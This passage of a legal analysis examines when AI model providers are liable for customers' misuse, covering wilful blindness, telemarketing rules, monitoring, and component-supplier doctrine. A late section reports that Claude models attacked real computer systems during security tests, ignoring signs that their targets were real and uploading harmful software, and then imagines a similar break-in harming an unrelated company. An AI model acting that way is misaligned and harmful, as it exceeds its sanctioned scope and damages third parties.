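**Deliberate avoidance**, or wilful blindness, means staying ignorant on purpose. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that avoidance counts as knowledge if the company believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

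**Actual notice** means the provider knows of a particular unlawful use. A provider has it once a consumer sends it a recording of the debt-relief agent's false promise and names the company.

Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. The law is much less settled on whether a company "knows" something that only its software has detected.

| Rule | State of mind required of the supplier |
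|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement after *Cox* | Intent that customers infringe |
| Aiding and abetting under *Taamneh* | Knowing and substantial help with the wrong |
| FCC fax rule | Actual notice, unless the supplier was highly involved |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Knowledge or conscious avoidance of knowledge |
| FTC's means-and-instrumentalities doctrine | Knowledge or reason to know |
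| EU hosting exemption, for damages | No exemption for a host that knew of facts making the illegality apparent |
| Negligence | None, if the supplier owed a duty of care and was careless |

A provider with a folder of alarming transcripts could therefore be safe under copyright law and in serious trouble under telemarketing law.

### The Telemarketing Sales Rule

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits deceptive sales calls, calls to numbers on the do-not-call list, most prerecorded sales messages, and charging for debt relief before settling any debt. A supplier breaks the rule by giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer when it knows, or consciously avoids knowing, that this customer is violating the rule. The help must be more than casual or incidental. When the FTC adopted the rule in 1995, it said conscious avoidance was meant for cases where nobody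 can prove actual knowledge but the evidence points to deliberate ignorance.

Courts have applied the rule to many kinds of helper. In the Tenth Circuit's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Chapman* (2013), the defendant had assisted companies that sold grant-related services and falsely told consumers they were likely to receive grants. In another case, a payment processor, Universal, handled card payments for a fraudulent scheme. The FTC alleged that Universal knew or consciously avoided knowing about the violations, according to the appeals court's opinion in the *Appendix to Universal Processing Petition* (2018). The court upheld an order making Universal jointly liable with the fraudsters, so the FTC could collect the whole sum from Universal.

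The knowledge required for liability can also vary within a single case. In 2023, Day Pacer, which sold prospective students' contact details, lost a case over calls that it and a marketing partner had made to numbers on the do-not-call list. JD Supra reports that the court found Day Pacer liable both for its own calls and for assisting the partner. Liability for assisting required at least deliberate ignorance, but executives who controlled the company could be personally liable for what they reasonably should have known.

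In *CFPB v. Rosen et al* (2022), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar claim against Credit Repair Cloud, a software supplier that sold products and services to people starting credit-repair businesses. The bureau accused the company of substantially assisting those customers in telemarketing and charging illegal advance fees. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to dismiss the case. A model provider would be in much the same business as Credit Repair Cloud if it sold debt-relief companies a ready-made sales agent, but not if it sold a general model.

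XCast Labs, a Los Angeles company that carried calls over the internet, allegedly transmitted billions of illegal robocalls. Regulators had warned it several times before they sued, according to Insurance Journal (2024). XCast, which was accused of ignoring what it carried, settled in January 2024 with a $10 million penalty, which the order suspended because the company could not pay. The order also requires XCast to screen its customers and the calls it carries, AllOnGeorgia reports.

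In the larger case, 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, its owner and a vice-president in May 2023. The states allege that Avid received more than 329 notices from an industry group that traces illegal calls to their source (Communications Litigation Today, 2024), and that the defendants "knew or consciously avoided knowing" they were routing such calls. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona refused to dismiss the case, *State of Arizona v. Michael D Lansky L.L.C*, in May 2024. According to *DISCOVERY DENIED!* (The Dame, 2026), the case was still in the evidence-gathering stage in July 2026, when the court ruled that Avid could not question Maryland separately about facts the lead states would cover.

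Cox avoided liability for copyright infringement after 163,148 notices, while Avid may be liable after 329. The outcomes may differ partly because the telemarketing rule expressly covers assistance and conscious avoidance, and the Copyright Act has no provision on either.

### A debt-relief case that failed

A real case closely resembles the debt-relief example. Atlas Marketing allegedly used a service called Stratics to leave recorded messages in people's voicemail without ringing their phones. The messages offered to get people out of credit card debt in 24 months. Stratics delivered more than 23 million of them between August and November 2020, and the government accused the company of knowingly assisting illegal telemarketing.

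In *United States of America v. Stratics Networks Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the claim against Stratics under Section 230, without deciding what Stratics knew. The court reasoned that Atlas, another defendant, had recorded the messages, and that Stratics could avoid liability only by screening what its users said. The judge asked the government's lawyers how Stratics could find the unlawful messages without reviewing their content, and they offered no method. The claims against Atlas went ahead.

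The court also held that Section 230 covers voicemail messages, even though people listen to them on a phone. Goldman, in *“Ringless Voicemail” Vendor Wins Section 230 Defense Against FTC*, thought the court could have strengthened this point by adding that the statute extends to networks that mainly carry audio.

*Stratics* gives a model provider only limited help. The company won because someone else supplied the words, whereas the debt-relief provider's model composes them. The court also said it might have ruled differently if Stratics served only telemarketers, or if a single telemarketing firm had designed the service. An agent built for one company's sales calls comes close to that description. *Stratics* also would not protect a provider from a TCPA claim. The court distinguished an earlier suit against Twitter over unwanted texts, in which Section 230 gave no protection because the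 TCPA prohibits such messages regardless of their content.

### What model providers look at

Model providers check most business traffic automatically. A classifier, usually a smaller model, scores each conversation for signs of a forbidden use such as fraud or weapons-making. If the score is high, the provider may block the reply or send the conversation to an employee, who may warn the customer or close the account.

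A high classifier score is weak evidence of misuse by itself. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. A provider could fairly say that a flag is grounds for suspicion but doesn't amount to knowledge. That argument is less convincing if one customer's account produces hundreds of flags and nobody reviews any of them.

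A provider can review a customer's conversations only for as long as it stores them. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the company normally kept prompts and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Google kept them for 55 days for the same purpose on its Gemini interface. Anthropic could keep conversations that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

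Some business customers negotiate zero retention, under which the provider processes conversations without storing them. Hospitals and banks want this because a transcript cannot leak if nobody keeps it. The provider can still monitor for misuse by running classifiers while the model is working. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep the classifiers' results even for these customers, and OpenAI still scanned images for child sexual abuse material. But a provider that has only classifier results may know that something is wrong with an account and have no stored conversations to review.

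Providers also publish reports on the misuse they find. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In October OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, and in November Google described malware that used Gemini to rewrite its own code. These reports make it hard for the companies to argue that they cannot see what customers do. But they mostly concern hackers, propagandists and scam networks. A false promise in an otherwise ordinary sales call is much harder to spot, because the classifier would need information about what the debt-relief programme can deliver.

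### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The most prominent test of what a provider must do when it knows of misuse involves a consumer's ChatGPT account, with no business customer between OpenAI and the user. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her conversations about gun violence, and the company had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police. After the ban, she opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT.

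Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have brought 41 suits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two OpenAI employees reviewed the account, believed that Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the community, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

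If the allegation about the reviewers is true, OpenAI had far more than general awareness. But American law does not usually require someone who learns of a danger to warn the people at risk, unless there is a special relationship. The plaintiff Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

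In September, OpenAI tried to move the dispute to Canada, arguing that British Columbia's courts were better placed to judge questions about local policing, mental-health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. In November, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all the suits.

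On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, with advice on weapons and explosives redacted. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable, and no ruling on its request for dismissal had appeared by December 5.

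Some of the claims don't depend on a duty to warn. One complaint alleges that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", which would be a product defect whether or not anyone at OpenAI read the conversations. An earlier suit, which Edelson PC brought for the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, combined evidence of a defect with evidence from monitoring. According to the firm's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the complaint alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged Raine's messages and that no meaningful intervention followed.

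In a business deployment, the provider knows which company holds the account but may not know who the end user is, which makes it harder to warn the police. Closing the account stops the whole deployment, and an established business cannot open another under a false name as easily as a teenager can.

### A promise to protect others

A provider with no general duty to watch may acquire one by promising to do so. The usual American statement of this rule is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies to someone who undertakes services for another party and should recognise that those services are necessary to protect a third person. If the undertaker is careless, it can be liable for the third person's physical harm when at least one of three further conditions is met:

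- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the undertaker had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person
- the harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on the undertaking

In a typical case, a firm hired to inspect the lift in an office building overlooks a worn cable. The owner relies on the firm's report, and a visitor is hurt. The visitor can sue the firm despite having no contract with it.

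Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to answer calls from patients recovering from surgery. The model provider promises to check the transcripts every morning for dangerous advice. One day the agent tells a patient that chest pain is normal, its reviewer misses it, and the patient has a heart attack that evening.

To decide whether the party that undertook a task increased the risk, courts usually compare the result with what would have happened if that party had done nothing. A reviewer who overlooks a transcript leaves the patient in the same position as no review would have, so this condition probably isn't met. It would be met if the provider had switched off the clinic's own alerts to avoid duplicates.

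**Taking over another's duty.** The clinic owes its patients reasonable care, which includes supervising what its agent tells them. If the contract makes the provider responsible for that supervision, the provider has taken over the clinic's duty and the condition is met. If the provider's check only supplements a nurse's daily review, many courts would say the duty stayed with the clinic.

**Reliance** is the patient's best argument if the clinic stopped reading transcripts because the provider was reading them. The clinic's reliance is enough, even if the patient had never heard of the provider.

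Routine scanning for abuse is less likely to create such a duty, because a provider that scans all traffic to enforce its own terms has not promised the clinic anything about patients. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have a similar difficulty under section 324A. On the reported facts, banning the account did not make the shooting more likely, and nobody in the town could have relied on monitoring they didn't know about. In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI announced that it might refer imminent threats to the police, but saying that it "might" do so is a weak basis for an undertaking.

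Section 230 can also defeat some claims based on a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and a Yahoo executive promised to have them removed. Yahoo did nothing for about two months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed what it undertook to do, because removing posts is a publisher's job. But it allowed her to sue over the broken promise itself, much as she could over a broken contract. A model provider could not rely on the ruling against her first claim if its model wrote the harmful words.

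### Whether it pays not to look

These rules seem to reward ignorance. The argument runs as follows:

1. A provider that reads customers' transcripts will sometimes discover wrongdoing.
2. Under several rules, a provider that knows of wrongdoing and keeps helping is liable.
3. A provider that does not read them will usually not know, and few rules require it to read them.
4. So a provider that cares only about its own liability should not look.

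The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true, but the liability comes from continuing to serve the customer after learning of the misuse. A provider that finds the debt-relief agent's false promises can tell the company to fix them and suspend the account if the company refuses. The real costs of monitoring are the staff to read the flags and the lost revenue from customers the provider has to drop. Those costs are considerable, and they would affect a provider paid for each sale more.

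The doctrine of wilful blindness weakens the third premise only to a limited extent. A provider has not taken deliberate steps to avoid a particular fact if it never had a monitoring programme, or if it offers zero retention to every bank for privacy reasons. The doctrine applies when the provider suspects misuse before it takes such steps. If an employee reports two alarming transcripts and a manager responds by moving that customer to zero retention, the zero-retention contract becomes evidence against the provider.

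Legislatures have also tried to protect companies that monitor. Section 230(c)(2) shields an online service from liability for voluntarily restricting, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. This mainly helps against claims by the customer, for example if the debt-relief company sues the provider for cutting off its agent. It does little against a consumer's claim that the provider saw a problem and did not act. The defence to that claim is Section 230(c)(1), which covers only information provided by someone else.

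Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a service does not lose its exemption from liability solely because it carries out voluntary investigations, in good faith and diligently, to find and remove illegal content. But a host that finds illegal content then knows about it and must act promptly to keep the exemption. Article 7 also preserves only an exemption that the service already has, and a model provider probably has none for its model's own replies.

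The dilemma is therefore real but narrower than it looks, and it is strongest for a provider that has no specific suspicion and would have to pay to search for misuse. Whether the law should push such a provider to search is part of the wider argument about incentives.

### The privacy of the people on the line

A provider that monitors conversations may be sued by the people whose conversations it reads. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from 1967, prohibits an outsider from listening in on a call without the consent of everyone on it. Courts disagree about whether a supplier that records or answers calls for a business counts as an outsider. Some treat the supplier as a tool, like a tape recorder the business owns, unless it uses the calls for its own purposes. Others treat it as an outsider if it is able to use the calls that way, even if it never does.

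In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a federal court in California took the second approach. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza, and an AI assistant from ConverseNow answered. It allegedly recorded her name, address and card details without telling her that another company was on the line. The complaint alleged that ConverseNow could use such calls to improve its own products. The court held that this capability was enough to make ConverseNow a possible third party to the call, and it refused to dismiss the wiretapping claim, though the allegations were still unproven.

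The decision gives providers a reason not to monitor, despite the pressure to do so. A provider that keeps recordings of debt-relief calls and learns from them is more likely to notice the false promises, but also more likely to count as an eavesdropper. A plaintiff could quote OpenAI's statement that it uses generalised lessons from its Presence deployments to support an eavesdropping claim. The California statute allows $5,000 per violation, ten times the basic award under the TCPA, so 1,000 recorded calls could cost $5 million.

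A contract can reduce the conflict by letting the provider review calls only to protect the customer and the people it calls, and by giving the provider no right to train on those calls. Even then, a plaintiff could argue that checking for misuse serves the provider's own interests. The simplest protection is to tell consumers at the start of the call that an AI company will process and review it, and to let them hang up.

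### The debt-relief transcripts

In this version of the debt-relief case, the company runs the campaign and the provider's only extra contribution is to read transcripts. What it learns depends partly on how often the agent lies. If the agent claims that no creditor can sue in 8% of calls, an employee who reads 50 transcripts at random has about a 98% chance of seeing the claim at least once:

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98

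If it happens in only 0.2% of calls, the chance falls to about 10%. If a provider read 50 transcripts and said it noticed nothing, that would be believable at this rate but, at the higher rate, only if its reviewer did not realise that the statement was false.

Once an employee recognises the false promise, the provider has actual knowledge. The company is breaking the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits misrepresenting a debt-relief service. As with Section 5 of the FTC Act, a violation does not require an intent to deceive. The model conducts every call, which is surely more than casual help. If the provider keeps it running unchanged, the FTC or a state could bring a strong case for substantial assistance, and the *Universal* decision suggests that the provider could owe everything the consumers lost. The consumers could rarely sue under the rule themselves, because a private suit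 requires more than $50,000 in actual damages for each person.

The provider can learn much less from the transcripts about the unwanted calls, although it would learn something if many consumers told the agent they were on the do-not-call list. A reviewer who read twenty such complaints and never asked the company whether it had checked its list would come close to conscious avoidance.

Suppose the provider had also promised the company to catch false claims before they did damage. The consumers probably still could not recover under Section 324A, because it covers physical harm and being sued by a creditor is a financial loss. The company could sue the provider for breach of contract and might recover some of what it had paid the consumers, depending on how the contract limits the provider's liability.

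With zero retention, the provider has no transcripts and probably doesn't know about the false promises at first. Then a consumer's lawyer sends it three recordings, which give it actual notice. The provider can ask for the company's own copies, demand a correction and suspend the agent in the meantime. If it does none of these things and the calls continue, zero retention will not protect it under the Telemarketing Sales Rule.

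## Building and integrating the customer's system

A provider's engineer could build the debt-relief company's calling system and leave out any check against the do-not-call list. The engineer would not have written any false statements and might not know of any unlawful calls, so the rules on authorship and knowledge would be of little help to a consumer. Product liability law has a rule for this kind of contribution, because manufacturers have long supplied parts for machines that other companies design.

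### The component supplier rule

Product liability makes the manufacturers and sellers of defective products pay for the injuries those products cause, often without proof of carelessness. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers companies that supply components. Justice Drowota (2001), in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, adopted section 5 for Tennessee after finding that every court to consider the underlying doctrine had accepted it. A supplier is liable for harm to people or property in either of two situations:

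- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and the defect causes the harm.

A brake that cracks in normal use falls under the first limb. A sound brake that is too weak for a heavy lorry falls under the second only if the brake maker helped design the lorry or choose the brake for it.

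McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a Memphis microwave oven factory. Komatsu made the presses, and each had a safety beam that stopped the line if anyone reached through it. But a robot stood in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. A colleague restarted the line while Davis was clearing scrap metal, and the press crushed his hand. Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory owner's specifications. Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press by itself.

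The main reason for protecting suppliers is that they usually know little about the finished product. If a supplier had to answer for every machine that contained its parts, it would need an expert in each customer's business to check the customer's plans. For the same reason, a supplier is usually not liable merely for meeting a buyer's specification. The buyer knows the rest of the machine and has decided what the part must do. A provider that sells only access to its model could make the same argument, since its customers may include banks, clinics and toy shops. The argument is much weaker for a provider whose engineer has spent months learning how one clinic works.

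### A conveyor belt and a speed controller

In *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting Co., Inc.*, a Rhode Island court applied the rule to two suppliers of the same machine and reached different results. Americo Buonanno, a supervisor at a recycling plant, lost his right arm from the elbow down after a conveyor belt pulled it into the unguarded gap between the belt and a pulley. The court, in a unanimous opinion by Justice Goldberg, declined to clear the pulley's distributor, but a majority of the justices wrote separately to clear its manufacturer.

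The manufacturer, EPT, had no relationship with the plant and no part in designing the conveyor. The pulley was harmless until someone fitted a belt to it, so the majority ruled for EPT. Goldberg would have let a jury decide whether EPT should have offered a safer design. The distributor, Colmar, was more involved. The welder who built the conveyor told Colmar its length and speed, and Colmar worked out which parts he needed and chose their manufacturers. There was also some evidence that Colmar and the plant had developed several belts together. The court held that a jcould find substantial participation by Colmar, despite its argument that it did not design conveyors and that the plant knew what it wanted.

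In Texas, Shannon Henry was hurt at an aluminium works when a winding machine started at full speed although his colleague had set it to slow. His employer, Alcoa, had designed the control panel. Toshiba had supplied the speed controller, a 46-page manual and a telephone number for questions. A jury awarded Henry and his wife $430,610, but in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, Justice Carter held that supplying a generic manual for a product with many uses was not substantial participation. A court would probably treat a model provider's public guides and ordinary technical support the same way.

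A component supplier must still warn buyers about the component's general dangers, but it normally need not warn a knowledgeable buyer about dangers specific to that buyer's use. A model provider would therefore be wise to tell all its customers that the model can invent facts. The rule would not require it to explain debt-relief law to customers that sell debt relief.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

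A federal court in Florida applied section 5 to AI in May 2025. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and he died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

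In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described three connections that Garcia alleged between Google and the app.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that they began work on their startup before leaving Google, and that Google invented and first built the model underlying the app.

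From May 2023 Google provided cloud access to the specialised chips that ran Character Technologies' model. In return, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model. Google also rehired the founders and took on several other key employees. This happened after Sewell's death, so it is better evidence of a close relationship between the two companies than of what harmed him.

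Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that the app contained no proprietary Google components. It also argued that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding wrongdoing.

The court allowed the component claim to proceed. It accepted that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used LaMDA-like technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. On integration, the court relied on her allegation that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration did not count as substantial participation, because most components have to fit the product they go into.

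The reasoning is weakest where it relies on cloud services. The app needed Google's chips, as it needed electricity, but neither determines how a chatbot talks to a teenager. If supplying computing power were enough, a provider that runs its model on its own machines could be substantially participating in every customer's product. The seat manufacturer in the earlier case arguably had more to do with the design of the car than a chip supplier has with the design of an app.

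Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the order could make any company that offers a model for use in other products strictly liable for harm those products cause. The order doesn't go that far, since the court rejected the theory based on published technology and emphasised Google's "considerable level of involvement". But the concern is understandable, because much of that involvement was cloud service.

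The court also allowed Garcia's claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing to proceed. Under Florida law, such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong, and ignoring warning signs is not enough. Google employees had studied the dangers of the company's conversational models and had warned that users might read too much meaning into generated text. The court found it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. That inference is generous, because a company can know about the risks of a model in 2021 without knowing what another company's app is doing two years later. Goldman points out that evidence of later safety fixes could also have defeated the inference.

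The claim also required substantial assistance, and the court distinguished *Taamneh* on this point. Twitter had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, whereas Google allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs and offered them only to sophisticated customers. This distinction matters to providers with embedded engineers, because those engineers are there to give tailored help.

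These rulings did not establish that Google had done anything wrong. When a defendant asks for dismissal early in a case, the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a valid claim. Google had not yet had a chance to prove, for example, that the app's model shared nothing important with LaMDA. The court did not decide whether the app was defective or whether a defect caused Sewell's death, and no jury considered those questions because Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

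### Embedded engineers and substantial participation

The Restatement's official comments give examples of work that does and does not amount to substantial participation. They were written with machinery in mind, but they can be applied to an AI agent that answers a clinic's telephone:

| Supplier's work | Substantial participation? | Equivalent at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a component specifically for the buyer's product | It can be | An engineer builds an agent for the clinic's patients |
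| Helping to change the buyer's product so that it can take the component | It can be | The engineer reorganises how the clinic handles calls |
| Playing a substantial role in choosing the component | It can be | The engineer decides which model should answer which calls |
| Building a component to the buyer's specifications | Not without a role in integrating it | The provider supplies a model that meets the clinic's written requirements |
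| Giving technical help or advice about the component | Not by itself | The provider explains how to adjust the length of the model's answers |

OpenAI's description of its embedded engineers fits the first three rows better than the last two. According to both its job advertisement and its Deployment Company's announcement, these engineers design and build customers' systems. A plaintiff could cite both documents as very clear descriptions of participation in design. However, a job advertisement describes what an employer hopes its staff will do, and a court would need evidence of what the engineer did for the particular customer.

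That evidence may be mixed. The OpenAI engineer who showed BBVA's risk team another way to build its credit-risk tool arguably gave advice, but it was about the design of the bank's tool, and the Restatement's exception covers advice about the component. The more an engineer's suggestions determine the structure of the customer's system, the less calling them advice should protect the provider.

Helping to integrate a model makes the provider liable only if the integration also makes the product defective. Suppose the engineer building the clinic's agent has it answer questions about symptoms itself, without passing urgent ones to a nurse. The agent tells a patient with chest pain to rest, and the patient has a heart attack. Even if the model is as accurate as any on the market, the system may be defective because it relies on the model for a decision that a nurse should make. If the engineer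 had included a transfer to a nurse and the clinic later removed it to save money, the provider would have a good defence.

Responsibility is harder to assign if a separate deployment company employs the engineer, because the company that participated in the design is then not the one that made the model.

### Approval by the customer

A provider could argue that its customer approved every design choice and was therefore the real designer. The component cases offer some support for this argument. The Texas court cleared Toshiba partly because Alcoa had total control over the design of its machine, and it relied on an earlier case in which a truck manufacturer had chosen the driver's seat and designed everything around it.

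But in those cases the buyer handled both design and approval. The recycling plant in Rhode Island could presumably have refused the parts Colmar selected, but Colmar still had to face trial. Section 5 requires the supplier to participate substantially, not to have the final say.

Approval should count for more when the customer understands what it is approving. A bank with its own AI team might reject two of an engineer's designs and rewrite a third, while a small clinic might sign a 40-page plan because the engineer recommended it. The courts that developed the component rule assumed that the buyer was the expert on the finished product. That assumption is only half true for many AI projects, because the engineer knows more than the clinic about how the model fails, even though the clinic knows more about patients.

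### Product or service

Another objection is that a model is a service, so product liability does not apply to it. The *Restatement* defines a product mainly as a tangible object, but it includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used much like tangible objects. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For example, they have rejected product liability claims over violent video games that allegedly inspired killings.

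The court in *Garcia* treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbots expressed. It cited a Florida decision that Lyft's app was a product in a case where a pedestrian alleged that the app had distracted the driver who hit him. Goldman thinks this distinction makes no sense because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it communicates. He would exclude all intangible things from product liability.

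Goldman's criticism is strongest when the words themselves do the harm. The debt-relief agent's false promise is an example, because a consumer would have to find a defect other than the words, perhaps the lack of a safeguard to stop the agent from making legal claims. The distinction works better for a system that calls the wrong people, since that fault has nothing to do with what the agent says. Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill discussed in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* that would bring AI systems under product liability law.

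An engineer's months of work in a customer's office look even more like a service than the model does. If the work counts as a service, an injured person could still hold the provider liable, but would usually have to prove that the provider was careless and owed them a duty of care. Whether a contractor owes that duty to its client's customers is an old legal question, and an important recent ruling on it came from a case about a data breach.

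### Accenture and the hotel guests

Accenture, a consulting and technology firm, began running computer systems for the Starwood hotel group in 2009. It managed Starwood's database of guest reservations, set firewall policies, monitored security alarms and audited the systems every quarter. It continued this work after Marriott bought Starwood in 2016. In 2018 Marriott disclosed that hackers had been taking data from the database for over four years. The breach affected at least 383 million guest records, including nearly 24 million passport numbers.

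Guests sued Accenture as well as Marriott, although they had no contract with Accenture. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss their negligence claims against Accenture under Maryland, Connecticut and Florida law (*In re Marriott International, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2020).

The guests' main obstacle in suing Accenture was that they had lost time and money but suffered no physical injury. Maryland courts usually reject such claims unless the parties have a contract or an "intimate nexus", a relationship close enough for the defendant to foresee whom it might have to compensate. The guests alleged that Accenture's contract with Starwood promised to protect the information of guests and customers with at least reasonable care. The court held that this was close enough. Accenture did not need to know each guest by name, because the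 guests belonged to a definite group that it had agreed to protect.

The court distinguished two cases Accenture cited, in which companies that handled payments owed no duty to the people whose data they lost. Those companies had only processed payments, while Starwood had hired Accenture to keep the data safe. A model provider that supplies only access is in some ways like the payment companies, but one whose engineer takes charge of making a customer's system safe for the public is more like Accenture.

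This ruling also came before any evidence, so it did not establish that Accenture had been careless. The later appeals concerned whether the guests could sue as a group. In the appeals court's second opinion on that question, written by Judge Harris (2025) in June 2025, the court held that the guests had waived class actions in the contract for Starwood's loyalty programme (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2025). It also threw out the classes against Accenture, because the lower court had justified them only in combination with those against Marriott. Without a class, few guests would find it worthwhile to sue over a stolen address, whatever duty Accenture owed them.

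A California federal court has since applied similar reasoning to a software supplier that was less involved with its customers. Hackers stole data from Accellion's file-transfer program, and the people whose data was taken sued the company. According to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024), the court found a duty of care plausible because the plaintiffs depended on Accellion for security, Accellion controlled the program and profited from it, and the affected group was limited. If other courts agree, a provider might owe a duty to the public without sending an engineer to the customer, at least for a risk that only the provider can control.

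### Dividing responsibility between the builders

Neither section 5 nor the Accenture ruling explains how to divide responsibility when a provider and a customer build a system together. Beatriz Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, draws on the law of components and raw materials to identify factors for courts to consider:

- the relative expertise of the parties
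- the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient
- the context in which the customer uses the system
- whether a component supplier should foresee the specific use and its risks
- how far each party participated in the outcome that caused the harm

These factors can be reasons to hold different parties responsible for different problems, even within one project. A model can't learn from training which numbers were added to the do-not-call list last week, so the efficient time to prevent unwanted calls is when someone connects the agent to the contact list. A tendency to make up legal assurances may be easier to reduce in training, where one improvement protects every customer's callers. Expertise is also divided, because the debt-relief company should know its industry's rules and the provider should know that its model sometimes makes them up.

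Foresight counts much more against a provider that embeds an engineer with the customer. A company that sells a general model can say that it did not foresee a particular clinic's use of it, but not if its own employee designed that use.

### When a faulty set-up meets a misaligned model

It can be hard to separate a defective component from defective integration, as when Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. A configuration mistake had connected the supposed simulations to the internet, but the models also discounted signs that their targets were real. One model uploaded harmful software to a public repository, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models were doing.

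Suppose something similar happens in a customer's office. The customer wants to test its defences, and a provider's engineer helps build the test environment, but a configuration mistake lets the model out. The model breaks into an unrelated company's computers and destroys files. That company sues both the customer and the provider.

The provider would blame the set-up more than the model, because the model had been told that its targets were imaginary, and attacking them was its job. The customer would answer that the model had noticed signs that the targets were real and kept attacking them.

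Both explanations can be true, because the break-in would not have happened if either the environment had been sealed or the model had stopped when it saw the evidence. In law, one injury can generally have more than one cause, so neither a configuration mistake nor a defective model excuses the other. Under section 5, the model's recklessness would fall under the first limb and the faulty environment under the second. If the customer built the environment alone, only the first limb would apply to the provider.

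Proving the first limb would still be difficult. Anthropic's description of its models as misaligned is not a legal finding that they were defective. Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The injured company might repeat the test with other models and show that most of them stop and report the problem. If none of them did, the provider could argue that no better design existed and that a sealed environment was the only reliable precaution. That argument would help the provider much less if its own engineer was responsible for sealing the environment.

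### The engineer at the debt-relief company

In this version of the debt-relief case, a provider's engineer spends four months at the company. The engineer connects the agent to the contact database and the dialling software, and designs a process in which the agent signs people up without a salesperson reviewing the call. The company's managers approve the plan. Nobody includes a check against the do-not-call list.

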